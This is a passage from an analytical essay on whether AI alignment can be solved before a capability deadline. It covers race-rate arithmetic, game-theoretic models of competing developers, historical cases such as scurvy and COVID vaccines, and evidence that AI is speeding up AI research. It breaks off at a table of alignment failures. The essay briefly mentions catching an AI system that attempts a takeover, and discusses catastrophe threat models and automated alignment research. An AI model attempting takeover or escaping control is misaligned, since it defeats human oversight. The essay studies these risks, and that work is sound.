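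Deutsch's thesis implies very little about the size of this fraction. It rules out the case where a solution is impossible, in which s and the chance of success would both be zero. When a solution is possible, s is still positive only if somebody is looking for one, and the chance of success can then be anywhere between almost zero and almost one.

Doubling both rates gives 0.2/0.6, which is still one in three, though the race lasts half as long on average. Doubling s alone raises the chance to one in two, and so does halving d alone. A head start also helps. If people begin work two years before the deadline can arrive, the chance that they find nothing in those years is e^(−2s), about 82 per cent. They then face the ordinary race, which they lose two times in three. Their overall chance of success is 1 − e^(−2s) × d/(s + d), or about 45 per cent. With these numbers, a two-year head start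 helps nearly as much as doubling the pace of research throughout.

Constant rates simplify the algebra but are not very realistic, because they imply that a researcher who has worked for ten years without success is no closer than on the first day. Many problems are solved in stages. If the solution needs two successive discoveries, each arriving at a rate of 0.2 a year, the average wait is still ten years, but the chance of finishing in time falls from one in three to one in four. With five stages at 0.5 a year each, it is about 19 per cent. The chance falls because a long chain of discoveries is much less likely than a single discovery to finish unusually early.

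### One try or many

The formula also assumes that a solution works once people have it. An example shows why Yudkowsky treats the time limit and the first critical try as separate difficulties. If each attempt at a problem has a 10 per cent chance of working, someone who gets one try has a 10 per cent chance of success. Someone who gets 22 independent tries at the same problem has about a 90 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, since the chance that every try fails is 0.9 to the power of 22, or just under 10 per cent.

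Suppose people have a one in three chance of finding a candidate solution in time, and the candidate then has an even chance of working on the one try that counts. Their overall chance of success is one in six. Without the deadline it would be one in two, and with unlimited instant retries it would be one in three. Either constraint alone therefore leaves at least an even chance of failure.

Retries help only if people survive the failures. Let p be the chance that a try works and q the chance that people survive a failed try. If they can keep trying for as long as they survive, their chance of eventual success is p/(1 − (1 − p)q). With p at 10 per cent, that is 18 per cent if they survive half of their failures, 53 per cent if they survive nine in ten, and 100 per cent only if they survive all of them.

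By the same arithmetic, having more developers can make a catastrophe more likely. If 22 developers each build a dangerous system, each has an independent 90 per cent chance of getting it right, and one failure is enough for a catastrophe, the chance that all of them succeed is about 10 per cent.

These calculations treat the chance of success per try as fixed, but people can raise it by practising. According to the online essay *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, they can also learn from failures that stop short of catastrophe, for example by catching a system that attempts a takeover. If practice raised the chance per try from 10 to 90 per cent, one try would give about the same chance of success as 22 tries at 10 per cent. The calculations don't show whether practice on weaker systems would help that much, and Yudkowsky doubts it would.

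### When to do the work

The race formula favors early work, but an hour of work may not be equally useful in every year. The philosopher Toby Ord considered this without equations in 2014, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*. He argued that people see the distant future less clearly than the near future, so someone who spends a decade making a particular kind of AI safer may find out that it was the wrong kind, or that better tools would have made the work easy. He thought it plausible that specific research done at the time had less than a tenth of the value it would have later.

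Other work is worth more when done early. Ord's examples were choosing a better direction, training, and persuading others to join. An early hour of recruitment might produce a hundred hours of work later. He also mentioned serial depth, the idea that some research stages have to happen in sequence, though he was least certain how much this mattered. His advice assumed, based on a survey of experts, that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away. On a much shorter schedule, recruits have less time to do enough work to justify the effort of recruiting them, and people can't postpone specialist research.

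Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, asked the same question about money. They built a tool to calculate the best spending schedule for funders who want to improve the odds that AGI goes well. They tentatively concluded that funders should spend at least 5 per cent of their capital each year, and in some cases up to 35 per cent. The actual rate at the time was at most 3 per cent. The calculation assumes that money can improve the odds.

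Other models have the danger shrink gradually instead of ending with a single discovery. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, guessed that a superintelligence built that year would have had a 50 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of alignment research would reduce this by about one percentage point. At that rate the problem takes about fifty years to solve, and a year's delay is worthwhile if it adds less than one point of risk from other sources. By his figures, natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes add only about 0.0001 of a point a year, so the case against delay depends on dangers that people create, such as engineered pathogens. McAleese called his estimates very uncertain. The constant rate is also a guess, since he assumed that growth in the number of researchers and the increasing relevance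 of their work would roughly offset diminishing returns.

### Whether safety can improve faster than danger

In the models so far, the race ends with the first event. But a developer who has made one system safe will probably go on to build a more powerful one, and the protection has to hold for that system too. In *AI Safety*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) use this to construct an argument against safety work. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. She asks for chalk, which would help her climb higher but wouldn't prevent the fall. Giving it to her would be wrong, because she would fall from a greater height.

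The argument about AI has the same form. Suppose that a safety failure is certain at some point, and that the more powerful AI is at the first failure, the worse we should expect the outcome to be. Suppose also that safety work postpones the first failure until AI is more powerful. Then safety work makes the expected outcome worse, so nobody should do it. Cappelen and his co-authors find this conclusion highly implausible and present the argument as a puzzle, asking which premise the reader will give up.

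One response is to deny that failure is certain. This position, called "Optimistic Optimism", requires safety to improve faster than danger increases. Matching the growth in danger is not enough. Suppose that the yearly hazard of catastrophe is the danger divided by the protection, and that it starts at 0.2. If danger and protection both double every year, the hazard stays at 0.2. The chance of a catastrophe within twenty years is then 98 per cent, and it approaches 100 per cent over longer periods. If danger doubles while protection triples, the hazard falls by a third every year. Its total over the whole future is about 0.49, so the chance that a catastrophe ever happens is 1 − e^(−0.49), or about 39 per cent.

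Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can keep winning in this way. Their "bottlenecking" objection is that every safety mechanism depends on fallible people and devices, such as regulators, programmers and power switches, whose reliability has an upper limit. They also describe a "perfection barrier" to safety. Hitting a bullseye that covers a tenth of a target can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the target, whereas a powerful system can do great damage without precision. Having AI do the safety work would not remove the danger, they argue, because the same abilities can cause harm, and even when safety and harm are evenly matched, chance will sometimes put harm ahead. They call this "equilibrium fluctuation" and compare it to Superman and Lex Luthor both growing stronger, where a single bad day for Superman could lead to disaster.

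These objections are plausible, but they are guesses about quantities. Nobody knows how high the ceiling on reliability is, and a low ceiling is fatal only if the danger keeps growing after reliability reaches it. People might stop building stronger systems, which the authors list among the replies that need more work. The argument also assumes that the first failure is the one that matters, and it counts any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths as a failure. Humanity would survive most such events and could learn from them. The authors answer that if safety measures make one climb worse, they make every climb worse. That would follow if the climber learned nothing between climbs, so they add that institutions learn too slowly to keep up with AI, which is also a claim about rates.

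### Developers who race each other

These models don't explain why the deadline comes as soon as it does. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) traced it to competition in *Racing to the Precipice*. In their model, several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between zero and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety precautions between zero and one. Its score is its capability minus its precautions, so more precautions slow a team down. The team with the highest score wins, and its level of precautions is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster.

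The teams also have a degree of enmity, e, which runs from zero, where they don't mind who wins, to one, where they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster. If nobody knows anybody's capability, including their own, a team that cuts its precautions slightly raises its chance of winning in proportion to 1/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth the level of precautions times the enmity. But the cut also adds risk in the one case in n, where n is the number of teams, that the team would have won anyway. The gain and loss balance when the level of precautions is μ/(en). This is the Nash equilibrium, where no team gains by changing only its own choice.

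If μ and e are both one, the risk of disaster is 50 per cent with two teams and 80 per cent with five. Halving e, the enmity between teams, lowers the risk to zero for two teams but only to 60 per cent for five. With two teams and both values back at one, the risk rises from 50 to 67 per cent if each team learns its own capability, because a team that knows it is weak has more reason to cut corners. In this simplified model, the first AI decides everything, each team chooses its precautions once, and nobody can negotiate.

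There is a little evidence that people behave like this. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind in a simulated race were more inclined to choose the unsafe option, and they responded to what their opponent had just done. An experimental game is very different from decision-making in a company, but the result suggests that competition can produce unsafe choices in people who aren't simply fond of risk.

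Rivals might also stop together. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind answered "I think so" when asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that all his competitors would pause too. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) begins from that exchange and models two firms. They raise the risk of disaster by developing the technology, but not by using what they already have, and a firm that stops developing it cannot start again. When the risk is high relative to the profits from going further, each firm wants to stop if and only if the other does. If each sees at once when its rival stops, both stop. If each learns of it slowly enough, it can be an equilibrium for both to race until disaster strikes, which then happens with probability one. When trust is low, because each firm thinks its rival may be the kind that never stops, every equilibrium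 ends in disaster.

The two models' findings about information are compatible because they concern different kinds of it. In one, a team that learns a rival is close behind has a reason to take risks, while in the other, a firm that can see its rival stop has a reason to stop too.

A second model, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026), includes safety progress. A safety threshold rises at a fixed speed, slower than the firms can go, and disaster is possible only while the leading firm is above it. Firms can pause and start again. If the danger above the threshold is low, the firms race, and if it is high, they keep to a safe pace without government intervention. In between, either can happen. Faster safety progress makes restraint easier, but even progress almost as fast as the firms' top speed doesn't rule out racing. The result depends on both firms knowing how dangerous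 the technology is, because a firm that thinks the danger is low will race even if the danger is high.

This limits what one developer can achieve alone. Suppose that, in the simple race, five developers could each bring on the deadline at a rate of 0.2 a year, so that d is 1. If s is 0.1, the chance of a solution in time is about 9 per cent. If one developer stops, the chance rises to about 11 per cent. If four stop, it is back to one in three.

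### Linked rates, pauses and missing measurements

The assumption that s and d are independent looks weakest when AI does the research. If AI sped up both safety research and the approach of the deadline tenfold, the chance of a solution in time would stay at one in three, but the race would last four months on average instead of forty. If safety research sped up only fivefold while the deadline approached ten times faster, the chance would fall to one in five. It would rise to one in two if safety research sped up tenfold and the deadline approached five times faster.

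The economist Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, has a more detailed model in which better AI speeds up the research that produces its successors. It covers the period from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that outperforms top experts at almost everything. Gan separates the hazard of operating a system from the hazard of advancing to a stronger one. The operating hazard builds up every month, while the hazard of advancing depends on how far developers advance. Slowing down adds months of operating hazard and leaves the hazard of advancing unchanged. A pause stops the hazard of advancing while it lasts. Safety knowledge reduces both hazards, and researchers can keep adding to it during a pause if they still have the computing power.

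In Gan's worked scenario, this period takes 18 months at full speed, and the leader can delay by at most 12 months because of a rival's progress, so it has 30 months in total. A regulator wants to cap the monthly hazard at about 5 per cent. To bring the final system under that cap, researchers must reduce its hazard by a factor of about 57. With all the lab's computing power, they can halve it every 2.9 months, so they need at least 17 of the 30 months. But if safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as Gan assumes, no allocation of computing power can meet both the cap and the deadline.

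Gan's figures come from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which put the probability of catastrophe at 75 per cent if development proceeds at full speed. Gan says the figures are not estimates and notes that others give much lower probabilities.

A pause deliberately moves the deadline, and its value depends on when it comes. In a related model, from *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the yield of safety research depends on how capable AI is. If stronger systems make better research assistants, there is a reason to wait before pausing, but waiting is also risky. In Gan's scenario, three quarters of the hazard falls in the last three of the 18 months, so a pause that comes slightly late misses most of it. Bostrom (2026) favours moving quickly to AGI in many cases and then pausing briefly before full deployment, and he thinks a badly run pause could do more harm than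 good. His calculation takes a person-affecting view, which roughly means that it counts what happens to particular people but not the loss of those who would never be born. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, which means that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. Someone who also counts future generations would accept much less risk.

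All of these models need numbers that nobody has. As Gan points out, nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in units of hazard. Researchers measure how fast AI is improving, but to turn that into d they would have to know how capable a system must be before its failure is irreversible. If d is 0.2 a year and s could be anything from 0.02 to 0.5, the chance of a solution in time is between 9 and 71 per cent.

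## How long soluble problems have taken in the past

Problems people have already solved might help narrow that range. They were certainly soluble, so the only questions left are how long the solutions took and whether they came soon enough to help.

According to the political scientist Thomas Homer-Dixon in *The Ingenuity Gap* (1995), societies supply practical ideas in two stages. First someone comes up with a possible solution, and then people deliver it and put it to use. A society can be quick at the first stage and slow at the second, and whether it meets a deadline depends on the total time.

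### Scurvy

Sailors on long voyages got scurvy because their food lacked vitamin C. On one of the ships that Lord Anson took round the world in the 1740s, scurvy killed at least 380 of a crew of 510. In May 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind took 12 scurvy patients aboard the *Salisbury* and compared six treatments then in use. The two men who ate oranges and lemons recovered fastest. Lind published the result in 1753, but the Admiralty did not begin issuing lemon juice in generous amounts until 1795, 48 years after the trial.

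The historian Ulrich Tröhler (2003), in *James Lind and scurvy*, a commentary for the James Lind Library, argues that the Admiralty's delay was understandable, at least in the first thirty years. The navy's Sick and Hurt Board had more suggestions about scurvy than it could handle, and lemon juice was an old remedy. Because fresh juice was hard to store, Lind recommended a concentrate made by heating the juice for several hours, which destroys much of the vitamin C. Later observers could not detect any benefit from it. Then Captain Cook came home from his second voyage without losing any of his 118 men to scurvy, and he praised an infusion of malt. Tröhler credits Cook's leadership and his supplies of fresh vegetables, but the Board followed Cook and made malt part of its official policy.

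*The strange disappearances of James Lind*, another article in the same library, lists other proposed explanations: Lind was unsure how lemon juice worked; he dedicated his book to Anson, who had little influence left as a patron; and the Admiralty's bureaucracy was slow.

In 1793 a fleet carrying plenty of lemon juice, preserved in alcohol, reached Madras after nineteen weeks without entering a port, and nobody aboard had scurvy. The physician Gilbert Blane, by then a member of the Board, used the result to finally change the Admiralty's mind. When the First Lord visited the naval hospital at Haslar in 1797 and asked to see a case of scurvy, the staff reportedly couldn't find one.

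It is hard to say how much of the 48 years was a delay in discovery and how much a delay in use. Lind had a good answer in 1747, but neither he nor the Board knew that it was the right one, or how to keep the juice from spoiling. Deutsch would rightly say that they lacked knowledge. Meanwhile, the Channel Fleet landed 2,400 scurvy cases after a six-week cruise in 1780 (Lloyd 1963). An AI developer could end up in the Board's position, with a sound alignment method among many unsound ones and no reliable way to tell them apart.

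### COVID-19 vaccines

In January 2020 scientists in China published the genome of the new coronavirus. Moderna had the sequence for its vaccine by the middle of that month, according to *Perspectives on RNA Vaccine Candidates for COVID-19*. The vaccine used messenger RNA, which makes the body's cells produce a protein from the virus so that the immune system will recognise it later. *Super-rapid race for saving lives by developing COVID-19 vaccines* dates the first human trial to 16 March, with 45 volunteers. A trial with 30,000 participants followed in July. British and American regulators authorised the first vaccines in December, about eleven months after scientists published the genome.

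The design took days only because researchers had already spent years working on messenger RNA and on the proteins of related viruses. In January nobody knew whether the design worked. Another company's messenger RNA vaccine, made by CureVac, was only about 48 per cent effective in a large trial in 2021. Most of the eleven months went on finding out which candidates worked and making enough doses.

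Barnsley, Olivera Mesa and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of the 100 days mission for vaccines on COVID-19*, estimated how much harm the wait for a vaccine did. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, wants the world to be able to produce a vaccine within 100 days of recognising a new threat. The researchers took a standard epidemic model, which tracks how many people are susceptible, exposed, infectious or recovered, and fitted it to excess deaths in 180 countries and territories, excluding China. They then simulated the pandemic with vaccination starting on 20 April 2020, which was 100 days after the genome was published and 232 days before vaccination actually began. They otherwise left each country's rollout unchanged.

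In this scenario, vaccines saved a further 8.33 million lives by the end of 2021, or 57 per cent of the excess deaths in that period. Of these, 4.80 million were in lower-middle-income countries and only 1.33 million in rich ones, where the real campaign had already prevented most of the deaths that vaccines could prevent. With no dose shortages and stronger health systems as well, the total rose to 11.01 million. Inventing the vaccine sooner accounts for about three quarters of that gain, and delivering it better accounts for the rest. In reality, more than 90 countries missed the World Health Organization's target of vaccinating 40 per cent of their people by the end of 2021.

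The estimate is better evidence that months mattered than of how much they mattered. The researchers give a range of 7.70 to 8.68 million for the main figure, which is narrower than our real uncertainty. For that figure, they assumed that governments would have kept the same restrictions despite having a vaccine. When they let countries lift restrictions after vaccinating enough people, the figure fell to 5.76 million. They also assumed that people could have found and tested a good vaccine in 100 days, and the virus might have evolved differently. CEPI funded the study, although the researchers say they had full freedom in designing it.

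CIDRAP's *COVID-19 vaccines saved an estimated 20 million lives in 1 year* reported an earlier estimate by some of the same researchers that the real campaign saved 19.8 million lives in its first year. So the vaccines came in time for about 20 million people and too late for perhaps eight million more. A late vaccine still protects people who haven't yet caught the disease, so a pandemic doesn't have a single deadline.

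In April 1984 the American health secretary, Margaret Heckler, said she hoped to have an AIDS vaccine ready for testing in about two years. More than forty years later, doctors still don't have one to give. Deutsch's thesis applies to an AIDS vaccine as much as to the vaccine discussed above, since no law of physics seems to forbid either.

### Ozone and Apollo

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees their chlorine. The chlorine then destroys ozone, which shields the ground from that light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. In 1985 British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was vanishing every spring. In 1987 governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which committed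 them to halving their use of CFCs. They later tightened it to a near-complete phase-out.

Thirteen years passed between the warning that CFCs could destroy ozone and the treaty to limit them, and phasing out the gases took longer. That was soon enough because the damage built up gradually and is reversible. Sunlight makes new ozone, so the layer recovers as the chlorine declines, and scientists expect it to return to its 1980 state over most of the world by about 2040. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and they could sell substitutes instead. Scientists could also measure the loss as it happened, which gave governments evidence to act on before most people suffered any harm.

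Luck helped too. Nobody had predicted the hole over Antarctica. Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in chemistry with Molina and Rowland, pointed out in his Nobel lecture that industry could have developed similar compounds with bromine in place of chlorine. Bromine destroys ozone far more efficiently, and he thought the world would have faced a catastrophic ozone hole everywhere, in every season, during the 1970s. Molina and Rowland's warning could then have come too late.

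Apollo is a good example of people meeting a deadline. In May 1961 Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to landing a man on the moon and bringing him home before the decade ended. The crew of Apollo 11 splashed down on 24 July 1969, with about five months to spare.

But Kennedy chose that deadline after his government had asked engineers what was feasible. In April 1961 the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun had advised Vice President Johnson that an all-out effort could achieve a landing in 1967 or 1968. A deadline is much easier to meet when it is chosen to suit the job. Congress also paid for the work, and NASA's spending peaked in the mid-1960s at more than 4 per cent of the federal budget. The Soviet Union tried to solve the same problem under the same laws of physics, but its moon rocket, the N1, failed on all four launches.

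Later in 1969, campaigners bought a newspaper advertisement that urged President Nixon to cure cancer. It quoted a doctor who thought the country lacked only the will, money and planning that had put a man on the moon, and it proposed finding a cure by the country's 200th birthday in 1976. Congress voted a large increase in funds in 1971, but there was still no cure by 1976.

### Open problems in mathematics

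Stories like these are a poor guide to how long a typical problem takes, because there are few of them and people tend to remember the unusual ones. Mathematics provides a longer list of problems. Historians often know when someone proposed a conjecture, a statement that somebody thinks is true but hasn't proved, and when someone settled it. Asya Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* describes how the research group AI Impacts collected the conjectures it found mentioned on Wikipedia in 2014 and updated their status in 2020. The group used the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a method from medical statistics that can estimate how long patients survive while some of them are still alive, and treated the conjectures that remain open as the surviving patients.

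The results fit an exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years, so about half of the conjectures were still open 117 years after they were proposed. At the corresponding hazard rate of about 0.6 per cent a year, the chance of settling a conjecture in its first ten years is about 6 per cent. If a solution had this hazard rate and the deadline had one of 20 per cent a year, the chance of finding the solution in time would be about 3 per cent.

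Bergal warns that people may forget old unsolved conjectures, which would make the typical wait look too short, and may also take more notice of especially hard ones, which would make it look too long. There are also few data points for the last hundred years. Most conjectures had only a handful of people working on them, whereas a problem that threatened everybody would presumably attract more.

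The AI-safety researcher Paul Christiano is much more hopeful. According to Rohin Shah's summary of an interview with him in the Alignment Newsletter, he believes people can usually solve a clean algorithmic problem within ten years or prove it impossible. By a clean problem he means roughly one that somebody can state precisely. On this view, a few years of failure are weak evidence about how hard a problem is, so nobody's being able to align a powerful AI yet is weak evidence that nobody will. Christiano thinks a proof of impossibility would also be useful, because it would help people agree not to build dangerous systems.

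Christiano and Bergal aren't describing quite the same things, since many of the conjectures on Wikipedia have nothing to do with algorithms. But there are exceptions even among algorithmic problems. Since the 1970s, researchers have looked for a fast way to split large numbers into their prime factors on an ordinary computer, because much of modern cryptography depends on nobody having one. They have neither found a method nor proved that none exists. Christiano said "usually", so one exception doesn't refute him, but it shows that a clean problem can stay open after clever people have worked on it for fifty years.

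Shah accepted the ten-year rule but denied that it applies to AI risk. Nobody has a formal statement of the problem that avoids intuitive ideas such as "trying to do something", so he expected it to be messier and perhaps to take longer. Christiano's answer was that if the clean versions turned out to be impossible, the remaining messy problem would need a concerted effort but would tend to be a long list of fairly easy tasks.

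Shah's objection seems right to me as far as it goes, because stating a problem is often part of the work. Physics World similarly says that posing a good mathematical problem takes a broader range of skills than solving one. But even a problem that anyone can state may need tools that don't exist yet. Fermat wrote down his last theorem in about 1637, and Andrew Wiles had to develop many new tools to prove it in the 1990s.

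### AI and the pace of discovery

These figures come from people working with little help from machines, and AI has already made them a less reliable guide. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of open problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom lists on a website. Scientific American reported that most of AI's early help on these problems was an enhanced literature search, although in at least two cases a model constructed an original proof with little human input. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that by April 2026, AI models working with varying degrees of independence had solved more than half of the problems in First Proof, a research-level challenge. In The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, the Fields Medal winner Timothy Gowers says that GPT 5.6 Pro twice solved,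 on its first attempt, a problem he had spent considerable time on.

AI has also drawn in more people. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes Wouter van Doorn, who works for a customer-service company and had almost completed a master's degree in mathematics ten years earlier. In 2024 he took six months off to do mathematics, partly because he saw how capable the models were becoming, and he became one of the most active commenters on Bloom's site. Deutsch remarks that easy problems can stay open because nobody finds them interesting, which suggests that extra attention alone would settle some of them.

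When a literature search turns up an old proof that solves a problem everybody thought was open, the delay was in using the solution, because the people who wanted it didn't know it existed.

So a half-life of 117 years is probably much too long for future clean mathematical problems. It is less clear how much this helps with alignment. Mathematicians can check a proof line by line, and computers can now check many proofs automatically, so it does little harm if a model produces a hundred wrong proofs before a right one. Nobody has a comparable test for whether a powerful AI system is safe. Faster research also helps people trying to build more powerful systems.

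### The ingenuity gap

Homer-Dixon mainly studied poor countries that were running short of cropland, water and forests. He defines ingenuity as ideas applied to practical problems, and measures a society's need for it by the amount required to stay as well off as before despite the shortage. An ingenuity gap opens when the need grows faster than the supply. He describes some societies as being in a race between the two.

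His most useful point is that a problem can damage people's ability to solve it. When land becomes scarce, small groups with money and influence defend their own share and block reforms that would help everyone else. Governments buy fertiliser first and pay for research into erosion-resistant crops later. Skilled people leave, and he cites a United Nations estimate that by 1987 nearly a third of Africa's highly skilled workers had moved to Europe. New technology also depends on what he calls social ingenuity, meaning ideas for building institutions such as markets, research agencies and honest courts. A country that lacks these may fail to use a technical solution that already exists elsewhere.

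Homer-Dixon admits that he has no precise measure of ingenuity and that his argument isn't quantitative. He also accepts that every generation feels it lives on the edge of chaos and that people often manage well in the end. Opponents such as the economist Julian Simon could point to a record of failed predictions of doom. They argued that scarcity raises prices, which gives people a reason to invent. Homer-Dixon agrees that this happens but thinks it won't always happen fast enough.

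He also objects to waiting until a shortage is critical and then trusting people to think of something. He calls this a huge gamble, since by then the soils and forests may be beyond repair. This is the deadline objection applied to farmland. But he expected such crises to be regional, so that some countries would have surplus food while others went hungry. Outsiders can send grain to a country that didn't solve its problem in time, but a global catastrophe would leave nobody outside it to help.

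In his later book *The Ingenuity Gap*, Homer-Dixon (2000) accuses the triumphant West of mistaking good luck for skill. The choice of chlorine over bromine is a fair example, since no chemist made it to protect the ozone layer.

Deutsch believes that pessimism has dominated almost every society, but that a few have escaped it. He guesses that each escape produced a "mini-enlightenment", in which a tradition of criticism led to a burst of progress in art, science and philosophy. His examples include ancient Athens and Renaissance Florence. He also guesses that each one soon ended, with the single exception "(so far)" of our own. This is weak evidence, since he admits that he doesn't know of any historian who has investigated the history of optimism.

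By his principle, the Athenians' problem of how to keep an open society going was soluble, but they didn't solve it in time. If his guess is right, the same thing usually happened to societies that thought as he recommends. Our own Enlightenment is like the conjectures still open in Bergal's data, in that we know how long it has lasted but not how it will end.

### Lost societies and single tries

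People remember the fight against scurvy, the ozone treaty and Apollo partly because they ended well. Choosing the AIDS vaccine, the war on cancer and the N1 instead would give the opposite impression. Bergal's list is fairer because it includes problems that are still open, but it leaves out conjectures that everyone has forgotten.

Societies that failed to solve a fatal problem are the hardest to count because they left few records. Norse settlers lived in Greenland for more than four centuries. The last written record of them is of a wedding in 1408, and historians still disagree about what went wrong afterwards. Other societies may have disappeared and left even less. We therefore know far more about how long solutions took than about how often they came too late.

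Nobody would survive to record a catastrophe that killed everyone, so any historian who looks back must find that none has happened. This survivorship bias makes the absence of such a catastrophe weaker evidence of safety than it looks.

The record also contains no case in which people had to solve a problem by a deadline, on the first try, with everyone's survival at stake. The first test of an atomic bomb, in July 1945, is perhaps the nearest. Physicists had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and they correctly calculated that it couldn't. But the disaster was physically impossible, so they only had to get a calculation right, not make a dangerous thing safe.

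Calculations of that kind can also go wrong. In 1954 American physicists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to yield about six megatons. It yielded fifteen, because they had overlooked a reaction in the lithium fuel, and the fallout sickened islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The physicists could correct the mistake before the next test.

Engineers sometimes succeed when they have only one try. The James Webb Space Telescope had to unfold itself too far from Earth for anyone to repair it, and NASA counted 344 parts or steps whose failure could have ended the mission. Everything worked, but the engineers had been free to postpone the launch until they were satisfied. NASA originally planned to launch the telescope in 2007, and it launched on Christmas Day 2021.

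## Whether AI safety work is keeping pace with AI development

NASA could delay its telescope launch for fourteen years because nothing forced it to launch sooner, but AI developers have rivals, and no developer knows how close it is to building a system whose failure would be irreversible. People can observe how fast AI is improving and what safety researchers have achieved so far, but not in the units used in the race formula.

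### When AI might do its own research

Forecasters usually predict milestones rather than the deadline itself. A very important milestone is the point at which AI can do AI research without human help. Developers could then use AI to build better AI, and use that to build still better AI, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. If this greatly sped up progress, safety researchers would have less time than they expected.

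The AI Futures Project, whose judgments Gan used for his scenario, forecasts two milestones. Lifland (2026) defines them in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. A "superhuman AI researcher" is as good at AI research as the best humans and automates it completely. A "top-expert-dominating AI" can automate nearly all white-collar work. In *AI 2027*, the group's April 2025 scenario, AI takes over AI research during 2027. The group offered this as one plausible story, and some of its members expected it to take longer. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz judged in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (November 2026) that events were running several months ahead of the scenario. He thought a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but allowed that the estimates might be wrong or developers might hit a bottleneck.

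The Forecasting Research Institute surveys experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, and their dates are much later. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports their answers from April and May. It counts a system as AGI only if it outperforms nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters. The experts' two answers together imply roughly a 40 per cent chance by 2050.

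Some of the gap between 2027 and 2050 comes from differing definitions, because a system could do excellent AI research and still be a poor lawyer. But in the scenario that Gan took from the AI Futures Project, AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts in 18 months. Someone who accepts that scenario would expect the two dates to be close together under either definition. The disagreement is mainly over whether automating AI research would quickly lead to AI that can do everything else.

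A system might be able to cause irreversible harm long before it could do every desk job, so none of these milestones is the deadline for safety work. Even if AGI in the institute's sense arrives in 2050, as forecast, safety researchers may need solutions well before then.

### How fast AI is speeding up AI research

The best public evidence on recursive self-improvement comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. From August to October 2026, a small METR team examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team saw internal data on computing power, staffing and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees.

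METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range for the true figure as 1.3 to 3 times. On the index of test scores that Anthropic uses, the figure was 1.9.

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the change. It tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees guessed that the newest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because a speedup for individual employees is not the same as a speedup for the company. A programmer who writes code 12 times faster may still wait just as long for an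 experiment to finish.

The figure of two is uncertain. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 if one includes models from other companies. The index covers tasks with clear answers, which may be the ones where AI is improving fastest. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the present look fast. Still, according to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI-safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

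METR found no major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident about this because its understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times during the work. New measurements may not settle the question soon. Later in November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

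If doubling the pace of AI development doubled the hazard rate of the deadline but didn't speed up safety research, the one-in-three chance of success in the earlier example would fall to one in five. But AI may be speeding up safety research too.

### The plan to automate alignment research

Developers have hoped for years that AI would help to align AI. In July 2023 OpenAI announced that within four years it would solve the core technical problems of aligning a superintelligence. It set up a team under its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike, and promised them a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as good as a human and run it on a large scale.

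In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI, and the company disbanded the Superalignment team they had led. Leike said publicly that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. The plan was meant to run four years, until July 2027. It lasted ten months and ended for reasons that had little to do with whether the problem was soluble.

Leike moved to Anthropic, where researchers have since tried a version of the same idea. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) described an experiment in using Claude for research on how to oversee AI systems smarter than people. In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, reported a larger study. They asked Claude to find ways of training ten kinds of bad behaviour out of AI models:

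| Failure | What the model does wrong |
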